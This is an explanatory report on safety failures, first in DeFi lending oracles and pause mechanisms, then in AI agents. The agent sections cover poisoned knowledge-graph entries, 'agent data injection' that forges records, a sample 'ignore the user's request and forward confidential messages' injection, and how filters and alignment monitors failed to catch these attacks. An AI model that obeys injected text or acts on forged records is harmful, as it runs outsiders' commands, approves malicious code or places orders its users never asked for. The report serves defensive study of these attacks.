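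Venus promised to monitor its feeds, switch to a second feed when the first stopped or deviated too far, and pause a single market if no second feed was available. A second feed would help only if it did not have the same minimum price.

Chainlink has since moved the responsibility for checking its prices to the platforms that use them. Its *Data Feeds API Reference* states that most feeds no longer use the minimum and maximum, and tells developers to consider building their own circuit breaker. *Selecting Quality Data Feeds*, also from Chainlink, lists options that include an automatic pause of limited length, a rule that the contract waits for a fresh price, and a manual switch that cuts the contract off from the feed. This arrangement makes sense because a lender knows how it will use a price and can refuse new loans while still accepting repayments. But a lender that adds no check of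 its own may have none.

### Vesu: liquidations at a wrong price

In September 2026, the Starknet lender Vesu received faulty prices from Pragma and kept running when it should have stopped. Whale Alert reports that the incorrect prices lasted only briefly but were followed by 47 liquidations affecting about $3 million of collateral. Vesu said its own contracts had worked as intended.

That is plausible, and it shows that a contract can work as designed and still give a wrong result. According to ChainSecurity's *VESU VesuV2 Audit*, Vesu's contract checks each loan using the oracle price and lets anyone liquidate a loan that fails the check. A wrong price alone can make a sound loan fail, as in the Dai liquidations of 2020.

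Vesu did have checks on its prices. OpenZeppelin (2025) describes prices calculated as the median of several sources, along with details such as the number of providers and the age of the latest update. ChainSecurity lists settings for how old a price may be, how many sources it needs and what period it covers. These settings can catch a price that is stale or has too few sources. A fresh price from enough sources can still be wrong, and to catch that, the contract would have to compare it with an earlier price or another oracle's price.

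A short halt to liquidations after any sudden jump might have prevented most of the harm, because the correct prices soon returned. But a contract can't predict how long a strange price will last. If the price has really fallen, every minute without liquidations increases the lenders' risk. Vesu's lenders would have had to accept that risk to protect its borrowers from a faulty oracle.

A liquidation is hard to undo because by then the collateral belongs to someone else. Vesu was trying to recover the money with help from Pragma, the Starknet Foundation and others.

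### Aave: a cap set below the true price

On 10 March 2026, a limit meant to protect the lending platform Aave caused liquidations by itself. The limit applied to wstETH, a token that represents ETH pledged to Ethereum's validators and the rewards it has earned. Aave values wstETH by its exchange rate with a related token, stETH. The rate rises slowly as rewards accumulate, so a sudden jump would suggest an error or an attack.

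Aave therefore uses a system called CAPO to put a ceiling on the rate. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), by the company that operated the system, explains how the contract calculates the ceiling:

highest allowed rate = reference rate + allowance for growth since the reference date

If the reported rate is above the ceiling, Aave uses the ceiling. The calculation works only if the reference rate corresponds to the reference date, which it did not on 10 March.

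| | stETH per wstETH |
|---|---|
| Reference rate before the update | 1.1572 |
| Intended new reference, the true rate seven days earlier | 1.2282 |
| Highest new reference the contract would accept | 1.1919 |
| Resulting ceiling | 1.1939 |
| True rate on the day | about 1.229 |

The contract allowed the reference rate to rise by at most 3% every three days, so reaching 1.2282 would have taken three updates over at least six days. The date had no such limit and moved to seven days earlier as planned. The contract then added seven days of growth to a rate that was far too low, which put the ceiling about 2.85% below the true rate.

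The old reference rate had been even lower, but its date was presumably much older, which allowed for more growth. The 3% restriction was also a safety measure, which limited how far one bad update could raise the ceiling. Combined with an unrestricted date, it caused a bad update.

An error of 2.85% would not matter to a borrower with a wide safety margin, but many of the affected borrowers were using E-Mode, a setting that allows larger loans when the prices of the collateral and the debt normally move together. Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. LlamaRisk, another risk company that works for Aave, puts the volume at roughly $26.6 million in its *Post-Mortem* (2026).

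The borrowers lost much less than that, because the liquidators also paid off the borrowers' debts. Chaos Labs estimates that liquidators gained about 382 ETH from the low price and about 116 ETH from the usual liquidation bonuses and fees, roughly $1 million in all. The 382 ETH is what one would expect from selling that much wstETH at a 2.85% discount. The lenders lost nothing. Aave recovered about 141 ETH, and Chaos Labs proposed that Aave's treasury pay the affected borrowers the rest.

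Chaos Labs called the incident a configuration problem and defended the design of both the ceiling and the program that updated it. LlamaRisk blamed the updating program, which had sent values that became inconsistent under the contract's known restrictions. In a later reply, Chaos Labs accepted responsibility as the operator. LlamaRisk used its report to ask for the power to approve such updates, so it has an interest here, but its technical point is strong. Simulating the update, or just comparing the new ceiling with the current rate, would have revealed the mistake.

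The update was the first from a newly deployed automated program. According to Rekt's *Aave*, it took effect one block after submission, with no human review. Before a platform gives a program this kind of authority, LlamaRisk recommends working out what happens if the program sends the most extreme values the contract will accept.

### Range, safe state and restart

A circuit breaker needs a known normal range that stays correct as conditions change. The exchange rate of wstETH is about as predictable as a price in DeFi can be, and its limit was still set wrong by mistake. LUNA's price was not predictable in that way. A minimum of $0.10 may have looked safely low when someone chose it, but the token could still fall below it.

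The system also needs a safe state to fall back to. For new loans, that is easy: the lender refuses them, and would-be borrowers wait. Existing loans have no equivalent, because their risk changes with the market whether or not the platform is running. (Someone who halts an AI agent halfway through a task can face a similar problem.)

Suppose a borrower owes $100 against collateral worth $150, and liquidation normally begins when the collateral falls to $120. The platform pauses everything for three days, and the collateral loses 40% of its value, falling to $90. Without the pause, a liquidator would probably have repaid the debt while the collateral still covered it. After the pause, the borrower has no reason to repay, and the lenders are $10 short.

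If the collateral instead falls by 25%, to $112.50, it still covers the debt, but the pause hurts the borrower. The borrower cannot repay or add collateral during the pause, and liquidators can act as soon as the platform reopens. The harm from a pause therefore depends on which functions it stops.

| What the lender stops | What this can prevent | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| New loans | Borrowing against overvalued collateral | People who want to borrow |
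| Liquidations | The sale of sound collateral at a wrong price | Lenders, if the collateral really falls |
| Repayments and new collateral | Attacks that use those functions | Borrowers, who cannot protect their loans |
| Withdrawals | An attacker taking money out | Depositors, who cannot leave |

Nostra's broad pause after the NSTR attack was still in force six days later, according to Rekt. Aave's response in March was much narrower. Chaos Labs cut the wstETH borrowing limit to one token in the two affected markets, corrected the reference values by hand, then proposed restoring the old limits.

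Restarting can be harder than stopping. A small group with emergency powers paused Venus in 2022, whereas reopening it required a vote and a 48-hour wait. If Venus had simply switched everything back on, liquidators could have acted immediately on three days of price changes. Venus Protocol's *Venus Luna Incident update 3* sets out a staged plan instead:

1. Turn off all price feeds, so that users can deposit and repay but nobody can borrow or liquidate.
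2. Reopen the platform and give borrowers 12 hours to repay.
3. Restore every price feed except those for LUNA and UST.
4. Stop counting LUNA and UST as collateral, then restore their feeds.
5. Give users until the end of the week to withdraw from those two markets.

The plan protected borrowers at some risk to lenders, because it left Venus without liquidations for about 80 hours during a market crash, from Thursday afternoon until late on Sunday. Borrowers had 12 hours to repay, half the time in the original proposal.

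Venus has since used narrower pauses. Chaos Labs' *ALPACA and rsETH Risk Update* describes how Venus and its risk adviser paused the market for the token ALPACA, but left others open, after the token's price rose thirtyfold in a week and then fell more than 65% within an hour. They paused the market for another token, rsETH, at about the same time.

In September 2025, however, Venus paused the whole platform after a phishing attack on one large user. The pause kept the attacker from moving the money. The Block's *Venus Protocol returns $11 million in crypto to phishing victim* reports that Venus recovered it by liquidating the attacker's account, which a community vote had approved. The victim called the pause "one of the hardest calls imaginable". All other users had to wait too. DL News reports that Venus planned to reopen partially first so that other borrowers could adjust their debts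 and avoid liquidation.

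## The Oracle Poisoning experiment, 2026: false data from a trusted tool

A lending contract has no way to question a false price unless its developers programmed one. An AI agent could in principle notice that something is wrong. In May 2026, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested whether agents do. They put false entries into a database that agents use to answer questions about a company's code. The entries contained no instructions, so this was a false-data attack and not prompt injection. (MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers both.)

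In the main test, nine language models accepted a false security claim in all 269 valid trials. But acceptance depended heavily on the wording of the question, the quality of the falsification and whether the agent had a second source to check.

### A safety check that did not exist

The database was a knowledge graph, which stores things as entries and the relationships between them as links. This one described a company's software in about 42 million entries, and its links showed relationships such as which piece of code calls which. An agent can find out what happens to a user's input much faster by querying the graph than by reading all the code.

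The researchers, several of whom work at Microsoft, first tested 19 false entries on the live system with its managers' permission, then deleted them all. Some of the entries described nonexistent code that supposedly made users' input safe before it reached a database. Before the researchers added these entries, an agent found no record of any protection and answered that it could not confirm there was any. With the entries in place, it concluded that the risk appeared to be dealt with.

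For the main test, the researchers gave each model a tool that always returned the same false entries. They asked whether the code was protected against a common attack, and the model decided for itself to call the tool. They ran 30 trials with each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One trial timed out, and in the other 269 the model accepted the false claim. The results were the same when the tool queried a real database that held the false entries. In a test of a different false claim, about which software package to use, the models accepted it in all 270 trials.

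The perfect score includes six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 trials in which it accepted the claim but added caveats. The researchers first classified these answers as mixed, then counted them as acceptances because the caveats had nothing to do with whether the data was true. If they are not counted as acceptances, Claude Sonnet 4.6's acceptance rate is 80%, and the total falls to 263 out of 269, or 98%.

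The agents had one source and no sign that it was wrong, so they probably could not have discovered the falsehood. The experiment shows that agents do not spot a well-made false entry unaided. A human analyst might have accepted the same entries, but the researchers did not test any people.

The experiment also covers only one company's system. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues judged from public documentation that four other products might have the same weakness, but did not attack any of them.

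### When agents did not accept the data

The researchers varied the quality of the falsification and the wording of the question with three of the models.

| False data and question | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously suspicious entries, yes-or-no question | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plausible entries with a visible inconsistency, yes-or-no question | 32% | 30% | 15% |
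| Entries that resemble genuine ones, yes-or-no question | 100% (80% on the strict count) | 100% | 100% |
| Entries that resemble genuine ones, open-ended question | 3% | 7% | 55% |

The models did not accept everything the tool returned, since clumsy falsifications failed completely. But a falsification did not have to be very good to deceive them. Someone who can read the database can see what genuine entries look like and imitate them.

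The open-ended question asked for an analysis of the code's security instead of a verdict. Acceptance fell mainly because the models hedged, which is different from detecting that the data was false. A hedged analysis may prompt a human reader to look further, but an agent that must itself approve or reject the code still needs a verdict, so its task is closer to the yes-or-no question. The researchers say yes-or-no questions are the most common kind that agents handle, but they give no figures.

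Attacks that used obviously dangerous content also mostly failed. When false entries presented insecure code as the company's usual practice, three models accepted it in only 0–20% of trials, with ten trials per model. The models had learned in training to recognise such code as bad practice, whatever the database contained. This would not protect them against a false statement that sounds reasonable.

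Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, found a similar pattern in agents that use published write-ups to look for security weaknesses. The researchers planted false write-ups in a private copy of a write-up collection. The agents rejected false claims that the code in front of them contradicted, but accepted claims about the behaviour of outside software that they could neither inspect nor recall from training.

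Park and colleagues also tested false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. The newer of two Claude models rejected the claims about all three well-documented vulnerabilities but accepted those about seven of the eight more recent ones. It rejected the eighth, which an earlier model had accepted, because it knew enough about the software. Better models can therefore resist more falsehoods about public facts, but this helps less with a company's internal records, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

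### Pasted text and tool results

How the data reached the model also mattered. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues pasted the false entries into the prompt as text, GPT-5.1 accepted the claim in none of 30 trials. When the same information came through a tool, it accepted the claim in all 30. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro also went from 0% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted almost everything either way.

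One explanation is that models treat a tool's result as an observation and pasted text as a claim, but the evidence for this is mixed. In a follow-up, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the false data in 16 combinations of channel, format and instructions, with ten trials of each. The model accepted the claim every time the data came as a user's text. Acceptance fell only in some of the combinations where a tool returned plain text instead of structured data, and the lowest rate was 40%. Delivery through a tool could therefore make false data less convincing to this model.

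Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the results of several kinds of tool and found that the type of data matters too. Across six models, agents adopted 40% of false calculations from a tool that runs code, but only 2% when the same results came as text from the user. They adopted 75% of false search results from a tool and 77% when the user supplied them as text.

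A test that pastes false data into the prompt can therefore make an agent look resistant when it would accept the same data from its tools. Testers need to send the false data through the channel the finished agent will use.

### Warnings and requests to reconsider

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues told models to verify every tool result independently and to treat all outside data as possibly compromised, but neither instruction had a measurable effect. The models acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. The paper gives no trial counts for this test, so it is hard to know how small an effect it could have detected.

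Other experiments have found some benefit from telling agents to check tool results. Yang and colleagues told agents to check conflicting results with further tool calls, which reduced how often they adopted false calculations from 40% to 30% and false search results from 75% to 70%. Telling agents to compare results with what they already knew worked slightly better for searches, reducing adoption of false results to 68%, but it also lowered their accuracy with correct search results from 94% to 91%.

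Park and colleagues had much more success by telling agents to separate the claims they could verify from those they could not. Adoption of the false data fell from 100% to about zero in five test cases. These agents could check claims against the program's source code. An agent whose only source is the falsified database cannot verify the data, even if it is firmly instructed to.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also tried asking the model, after each answer, to review its evidence and consider whether any of the data might be unreliable. They did this with both false and true data.

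| How often the model raised doubts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the data was false | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |
| When the data was true | 100% | 96.7% | 73.3% |

The request made the models more sceptical but no better at telling true data from false. A developer who looked only at the first row would think the defence was nearly perfect.

Asking a more specific question, whether an attacker might have planted a particular entry, appeared to work. The three models then caught the falsehood in 96.7–100% of trials with tool results. But the researchers report no false-alarm rate for this question, so it may have made the models doubt genuine entries too. The tool also returned identical data whatever the model asked, which may have looked suspicious to a model already considering an attack. In practice, a defender who already suspects a particular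 entry could just look it up in the code.

### Comparing the data with an earlier copy

A database can keep past snapshots so that an agent can see what has changed. In the experiment, when an earlier snapshot did not contain the supposed protection, agents identified the entry as recent and flagged it as suspicious.

Comparing snapshots did not expose false changes to existing entries. The researchers showed three models an older version of an entry, which recorded no protection, and a newer version, which recorded a fix. The models accepted the newer version in 88 of 89 trials (96.6–100% by model). They read the difference as an ordinary update, since a real fix would have changed the entry in the same way. The researchers supplied the data in the prompt rather than through a tool, but acceptance was already so high that using a tool could hardly have raised it.

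A limit on how much a value can change can catch a false price, but it would not help here, because a false change from "unprotected" to "protected" is the same size as a true one. Evidence elsewhere can distinguish them, since a genuine repair normally leaves a change in the source code and a record of who approved it. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues suggest checking for these traces automatically, but they have not tested the idea.

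### Checking against the source code

The most promising result came from giving agents a second tool, which searched the source code itself. The search showed that the supposed protection did not exist. The researchers ran ten trials with each of three models, and two of GPT-5-mini's trials failed for technical reasons.

| Response | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
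| Accepted the false claim | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pointed out the contradiction | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| Rejected the claim | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixed answer | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid trials | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Acceptance fell from 100% with one tool to between 0% and 25% with two. The samples are small, so a model that accepted the claim in none of ten trials could still have a true acceptance rate of about 30%. The four mixed answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 add to the uncertainty. In the main test, the researchers counted such answers as acceptances if they went along with the false claim, but they do not report doing so in the two-tool test.

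Even so, the reason for the improvement is clear. The knowledge graph describes the code, so when the two disagree about whether a piece of code exists, the code is right. An agent that can check the primary record does not need a majority of sources, whereas Nostra's oracle had two conflicting quotes and no reason to prefer either.

The second source also has to be complete enough for a missing record to be evidence that something doesn't exist. In an earlier trial, an agent looked for the supposed protection in the company's records of planned and finished work and found nothing. It kept its conclusion, explaining that not all code changes appear in those records. That explanation was reasonable because such records often have gaps, but it wouldn't apply to a search of the full source code.

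Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, isolated the effect of the second source more carefully. They altered the results that data-analysis tools returned but left the original tables intact. In one test, agents that had received false data on 24 tasks got a second look, with two attempts per task. When the second look returned accurate data, agents that started afresh were right in all 48 attempts, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right in 47. When it returned false data again, neither group was right in any attempt.

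In a larger test of 118 tasks, only the first relevant result was false. Agents that solved each task once were right 89% of the time. Accuracy rose to 100% when agents solved the task again from scratch, but only to 90% when they were given their first answer and told to check it. Seeing the earlier answer may have anchored the second attempt. Solving the task again from scratch roughly doubled the average running time, from 17 to 36 seconds.

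Agents sometimes checked the data and still gave the false answer. Tao and Yin found 101 such cases in 1,572 runs where later results could also be false. In 78 of those cases, every relevant check returned false data, while the other 23 included at least one unaltered result. How often an agent checks its data is therefore a poor measure of its safety.

An attacker who knows about the cross-check could also try to falsify the source code. That is much harder, because code changes usually need another person's approval and leave a permanent record. But most facts on the web have no primary record that an agent can search so easily.

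### What a false entry costs

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs to change only one or two entries to produce a particular false conclusion. The falsehood in the main test used three entries, out of 42 million in the live system. A larger liquidity pool costs more to manipulate, but the size of the database gave no protection, because a query returns only the entries that match it and leaves out the millions of accurate ones about other things.

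The attacker's main obstacle is getting permission to write to the database. In the system studied, the agents' tools connected through a shared account that could change entries as well as read them. Any authenticated user could therefore alter the data that everyone else's agents relied on, without the review that a code change would need.

Giving the tools read-only access closes this route completely. It usually takes a single configuration change, works the same way for every model and raises no false alarms. But it also stops legitimate changes through the same tools, and it does not block other ways into the database, such as the software that loads its data or an administrator's account. The attack on Ostium came through a system of that kind.

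An attacker often needs no special access to plant false information in public sources. Park and colleagues report that each of their false write-ups took about 30 to 60 minutes to produce, and that a single one could mislead every agent that retrieved it. Agents that retrieved several sources adopted the false claims less often when some of the sources were correct, but retrieving more sources did not help when no correct one existed. The risk is therefore especially high just after a new vulnerability becomes public, when little reliable information is available.

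Planting a false document does not guarantee the answer the attacker wants. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes an attack that uses false passages to corrupt a knowledge graph of building rules. In one set of tests, the attack disrupted 52% of the answers, but only 18% contained the attacker's chosen value. It is easier to make an agent fail than to make it reach a particular false conclusion.

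### Tests on newer models

Newer models have replaced those in the Oracle Poisoning study, and no one appears to have published a direct replication on the newer models. The closest test is by Yang and colleagues, who replaced the correct answers in web search results with plausible wrong ones, such as the name of a former office-holder. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49% and 59% of the false answers they received.

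These rates are well below 100%, but they do not show that newer models are more careful. The questions concerned public facts, which the models might already know, whereas the Oracle Poisoning questions concerned a company's internal code. The four models still adopted the false answer 33–40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) similarly found that agents whose tools kept returning misleading results could do worse than agents that received no results.

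Users would rarely have known anything was wrong. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, which used 14 other models, only 4% of the answers that repeated false search results or calculations came with a warning. But when two Qwen models gave a false calculation as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of cases and the correct value in 64–73%. A monitor that reads the reasoning might catch some errors that the final answer doesn't reveal.

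The most recent evidence is *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt et al., October 2026), which tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on simulated patient records. In some cases, one outside document contained a misleading statement, such as a letter that placed a collapsed lung on the wrong side of the body. Without extra safeguards, the agents made at least one serious error in 14.9% of cases with accurate documents and 25.0% of cases with a misleading one. These rates are much lower than in the Oracle Poisoning test, perhaps partly because the agents had other documents to consult.

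The researchers then added checks that ran before each change to a record. Fixed rules tested, for example, whether a cited document existed and was up to date, and a second language model compared the proposed change with the documents. Together, the checks reduced serious errors across all cases from 19.4% to 13.2%, but 17.4% of the cases with a misleading document still ended in a serious error. About two thirds of the actions the checks blocked were correct.

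The agents had usually read the misleading document and misjudged it. The fixed rules could not catch a false statement in a genuine, current document, just as Ostium's contracts could not catch a false price with a valid signature. For two of the agents, Eminovic and colleagues also replaced the checking model with the more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5, but errors did not fall any further. The stronger checker had the same documents as the agent, so it had no better evidence about which documents were right.

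## Agent Data Injection, 2026: retrieved text mistaken for trusted data

A lending contract reads a price oracle's number from a fixed field. Whoever controls that field can supply a wrong number, as the attacker did at Ostium, but the number can't change the record of who signed it or make the contract skip a check. Text that reaches an AI agent isn't limited in these ways. The user's request, the labels a tool adds and the words an outsider wrote on a web page all reach the language model through the same channel, and the model has to infer which is which.

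An AI agent can mistake outside text for an instruction, which is prompt injection. It can also mistake outside text for a trusted record, such as the name of a comment's author or the agent's own action history. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) named this second kind of attack agent data injection and showed that it works against agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

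### Forged instructions and forged records

In a typical prompt injection, a stranger sends an email that tells the agent to ignore the user's request and forward confidential messages. The agent reads the email during another task, treats the text as a command and follows it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker writes something the agent will later read instead of talking to it directly.

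Agent Data Injection makes a model mistake untrusted text for trusted data, without needing to give it a command. For example, an email tool usually returns a sender's address and a message body. Choi and colleagues class the address as trusted because the mail service supplies it, and the body as untrusted because the sender can write anything there. Suppose a user tells an agent to act only on requests from a manager. This rule works as long as the model reads the address the mail service supplied. In the attack, the model mistakes some of the body text for a separate trusted record, so a stranger's request seems to come from the manager even though the mail service and the tool both worked correctly.

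The paper expresses the difference in symbols. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, which in both cases is really part of *U*.

| Attack | What the model receives | What it responds to, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | *I*, *T*, *U* + *A* | *I* + *A*, *T*, *U* |
| Agent Data Injection | *I*, *T*, *U* + *A* | *I*, *T* + *A*, *U* |

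In the second case, the agent still follows the user's original instructions, but it has a false record of who said what or of what it has already checked.

A false-data attack can succeed without this kind of confusion. If a job applicant invents an employer on a CV, the model may correctly identify the claim as the applicant's and still believe it.

### Tests on six agents

Choi and colleagues tried the attack on three web-browsing agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. They placed a crafted review on a shopping page and asked each agent to summarise the reviews. The agents mistook part of the review for one of the page's own controls and clicked a button the user had not asked for. In a short note in *Agent Data Injection*, Choi reports that on Claude in Chrome this led to an order for an unwanted product.

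Three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI, failed in two other situations. In one, the user asked the agent to apply a fix recommended by a project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code. The agent mistook an outsider's comment for the maintainer's and ran the outsider's command on the user's computer. When the same comment came openly from an unknown user, the agents generally refused to run the command.

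In the other, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and accept it if it was safe. The agent mistook text in the description for a record that it had already read the code, so it approved malicious code without looking at it. All three coding agents asked the user for permission first, but the reasons they displayed repeated the mistake.

One browser agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, resisted the attack because it gives each control on a page a random code. An outsider who can't predict the code can't convincingly forge a reference to the control.

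The researchers reported the flaws to all four developers before submitting the paper. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged them, while Nanobrowser had not replied. But Choi writes that the browser attack still worked with Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than any model tested in the paper. Users may not hear about such problems from the developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes companies that paid people for finding flaws in their agents but were reluctant to publish the details.

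### How often models misread a record

To measure how often the attacks work, Choi and colleagues gave six models the kind of data that tools return, including emails, calendar entries and web pages, and asked simple questions such as who wrote the first comment. They counted an attack as successful if the model answered with the attacker's data.

| Model | Success on structured records | Success on web pages |
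|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models answered the same kinds of question correctly 81–85% of the time for structured records and 98–100% of the time for web pages. The web attack figures in the table are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they may rest on as few as 15 attacks per model. The gaps between models therefore deserve less weight than the fact that every model failed.

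A second experiment tested complete agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, messaging, file storage and travel. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, which had been trained to resist prompt injection. Only 0.2% of 935 ordinary prompt injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 Agent Data Injection attacks.

Two common safeguards barely changed the second figure. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that scans incoming text for disguised instructions, caught about a third of the prompt injections and none of the 108 forged records. The attack rate with the filter on was 50.0%. LlamaFirewall AlignmentCheck uses another model to judge whether the agent's actions match the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but it identified the forged data as the reason in only one of those 14. The attack rate with AlignmentCheck on was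 45.4%.

The user had asked for the maintainer's fix, and the agent was trying to apply it. AlignmentCheck failed because it misidentified the comment's author, as the agent had, so the action appeared to match the user's request.

### The case that the weakness is architectural

Simon Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection in September 2022. The security specialists Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan credit him with seeing that better filtering would not be enough (*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier on Security, 2025). A language model treats all its input the same way, which lets it follow requests in ordinary language but leaves it with no separate place for commands and no built-in rule about whose commands count.

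SQL injection is an older version of the same problem. An attacker types part of a database command into a form that expects a name or a date. Programmers can prevent this reliably because a database follows exact rules about where a command ends and data begins, and they can send the two separately. A language model has to judge the boundary from the text. It may be right nearly every time, but an attacker can write the text to make it misjudge.

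Schneier and Raghavan argue that the obvious repairs fail. An attacker can imitate the marks developers use to show where outside text begins and ends, and can claim a higher rank if developers rank some instructions above others. Adding a second model adds another target. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges". They conclude that prompt injection may be unsolvable in present-day language models. In a quotation that Willison (2025) republished, Schneier said more bluntly that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks".

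The argument about the model is strong, and the results on forged records support it. GPT-5.2 had learned to resist outside text that looked like a command, but it could not reliably tell a real record from a forged one. The argument about the whole agent is weaker. Schneier and Raghavan write that nobody can build reliable systems on unreliable foundations, but a reader replied in the comments that shops, hospitals and governments all run on unreliable humans. An agent also contains ordinary software, which can enforce a rule even when the model accepts false data.

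### What training has achieved

OpenAI trains its models to resist the attack and puts further safeguards around them. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate malicious instructions, and trained the model to resist them while trying to keep it useful on legitimate tasks. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools.

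OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in the company's own tests, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an eighteenth of the earlier rate. Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran a harder evaluation using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards and 27.0% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of those attacks were presumably written before anyone could study Astra, since they came from contests in the first months of 2026. An attacker who adapts to a particular model may do better. The Next Web mentions a review of 78 studies,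 published in January, in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time. Those agents were older, so the figure doesn't apply directly to Astra, but it is a reason to think attackers could succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks does.

In another OpenAI test, an agent that was supposed to be browsing found a simulated message board containing messages with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

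*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports improved resistance to indirect prompt injection. It also reports a relative weakness in Mythos 5.1, which too readily accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify. This is similar to accepting a forged record of who wrote a comment.

So training works, and the remaining disagreement is largely about how low the failure rate has to be. A rate of 0.21% seems negligible for an agent that summarises the news, but an attacker can send an email agent as many messages as they like. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and monitoring might catch someone who sends hundreds of messages.

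The late-2026 figures also concern disguised instructions, whereas Agent Data Injection forges records. GPT-5.2 is evidence that a model can resist disguised instructions very well and forged records poorly. Astra may be better at both, and developers could probably include forged records in training, as Choi and colleagues suggest. But a model trained on examples of a known attack is still exposed to variants missing from those examples.

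### Narrowing what outside text can do

Developers can give an agent some of the protection of a fixed price field by restricting what passes from outside text to the part of the agent that acts.

Typed extraction does this with two language models. The main model chooses the actions and never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and it returns only the requested values. If each value must have a fixed type, such as a date, an amount of money or a choice from a short list, ordinary code can reject everything else, including an instruction like "forward the confidential messages" in a date field. A free-text summary offers far less protection because it can contain the attacker's words.

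Choi and colleagues tested the two-model design with CaMeL, an open-source defence, first with its other protections off. Agent Data Injection succeeded in 25.0% of attacks, about half the rate without a defence. That reduction counts against the essay's complaint that a second model only adds a target. The attacks that still succeeded did so because the quarantined model misread the records and returned values the attacker had chosen, which the main model then treated as correct.

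Another approach is to plan before reading. The agent lists its steps from the user's request alone, so a web page can't add a step. But many of the details those steps need still come from outside. The plan "read the invoice, then pay it" stays the same whatever account number the invoice contains. IsolateGPT, a system that separates planning from execution, reduced the attack success rate only to 40.7%. Fixing every detail in advance would protect more, but the agent couldn't respond to what it finds. Many useful tasks depend on that response, such as choosing a supplier when the user doesn't know which one to pick.

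Information-flow control, which Choi and colleagues call data flow tracking, adds a label to each piece of data and enforces it with ordinary software:

1. The software records where each value came from, such as the user, an address book or an outsider's email.
2. Anything the agent derives from a value inherits its label, so a total calculated from an untrusted invoice is untrusted too.
3. Before a sensitive action, a rule checks the labels on everything that went into it, and blocks the action if an untrusted source had a say in something it should not.

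With such a rule, the payment won't go through even if an email fools the model, because the software checks the label regardless of how the model classifies the sender. This check is the closest equivalent an agent has to the fixed field of a price feed.

The labels also have to follow indirect influence. Suppose an email says a regular supplier's bill is overdue, and the agent pays it using the amount and account number from the company's own records. The email caused the payment, even though the payment contains no value from the email. CaMeL tracks this kind of influence only in its strict mode.

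In the test, strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, while normal mode let through 23.1%, hardly fewer than the two-model design alone. The researchers traced normal mode's poor result to a bug that removed a value's label when the quarantined model extracted it. As with the averaging window at Inverse Finance, the protection was in the design but missing from the running code.

### The price in usefulness

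Strict mode also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes on field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which restricts actions by rule | 22.2% | 81.4% |
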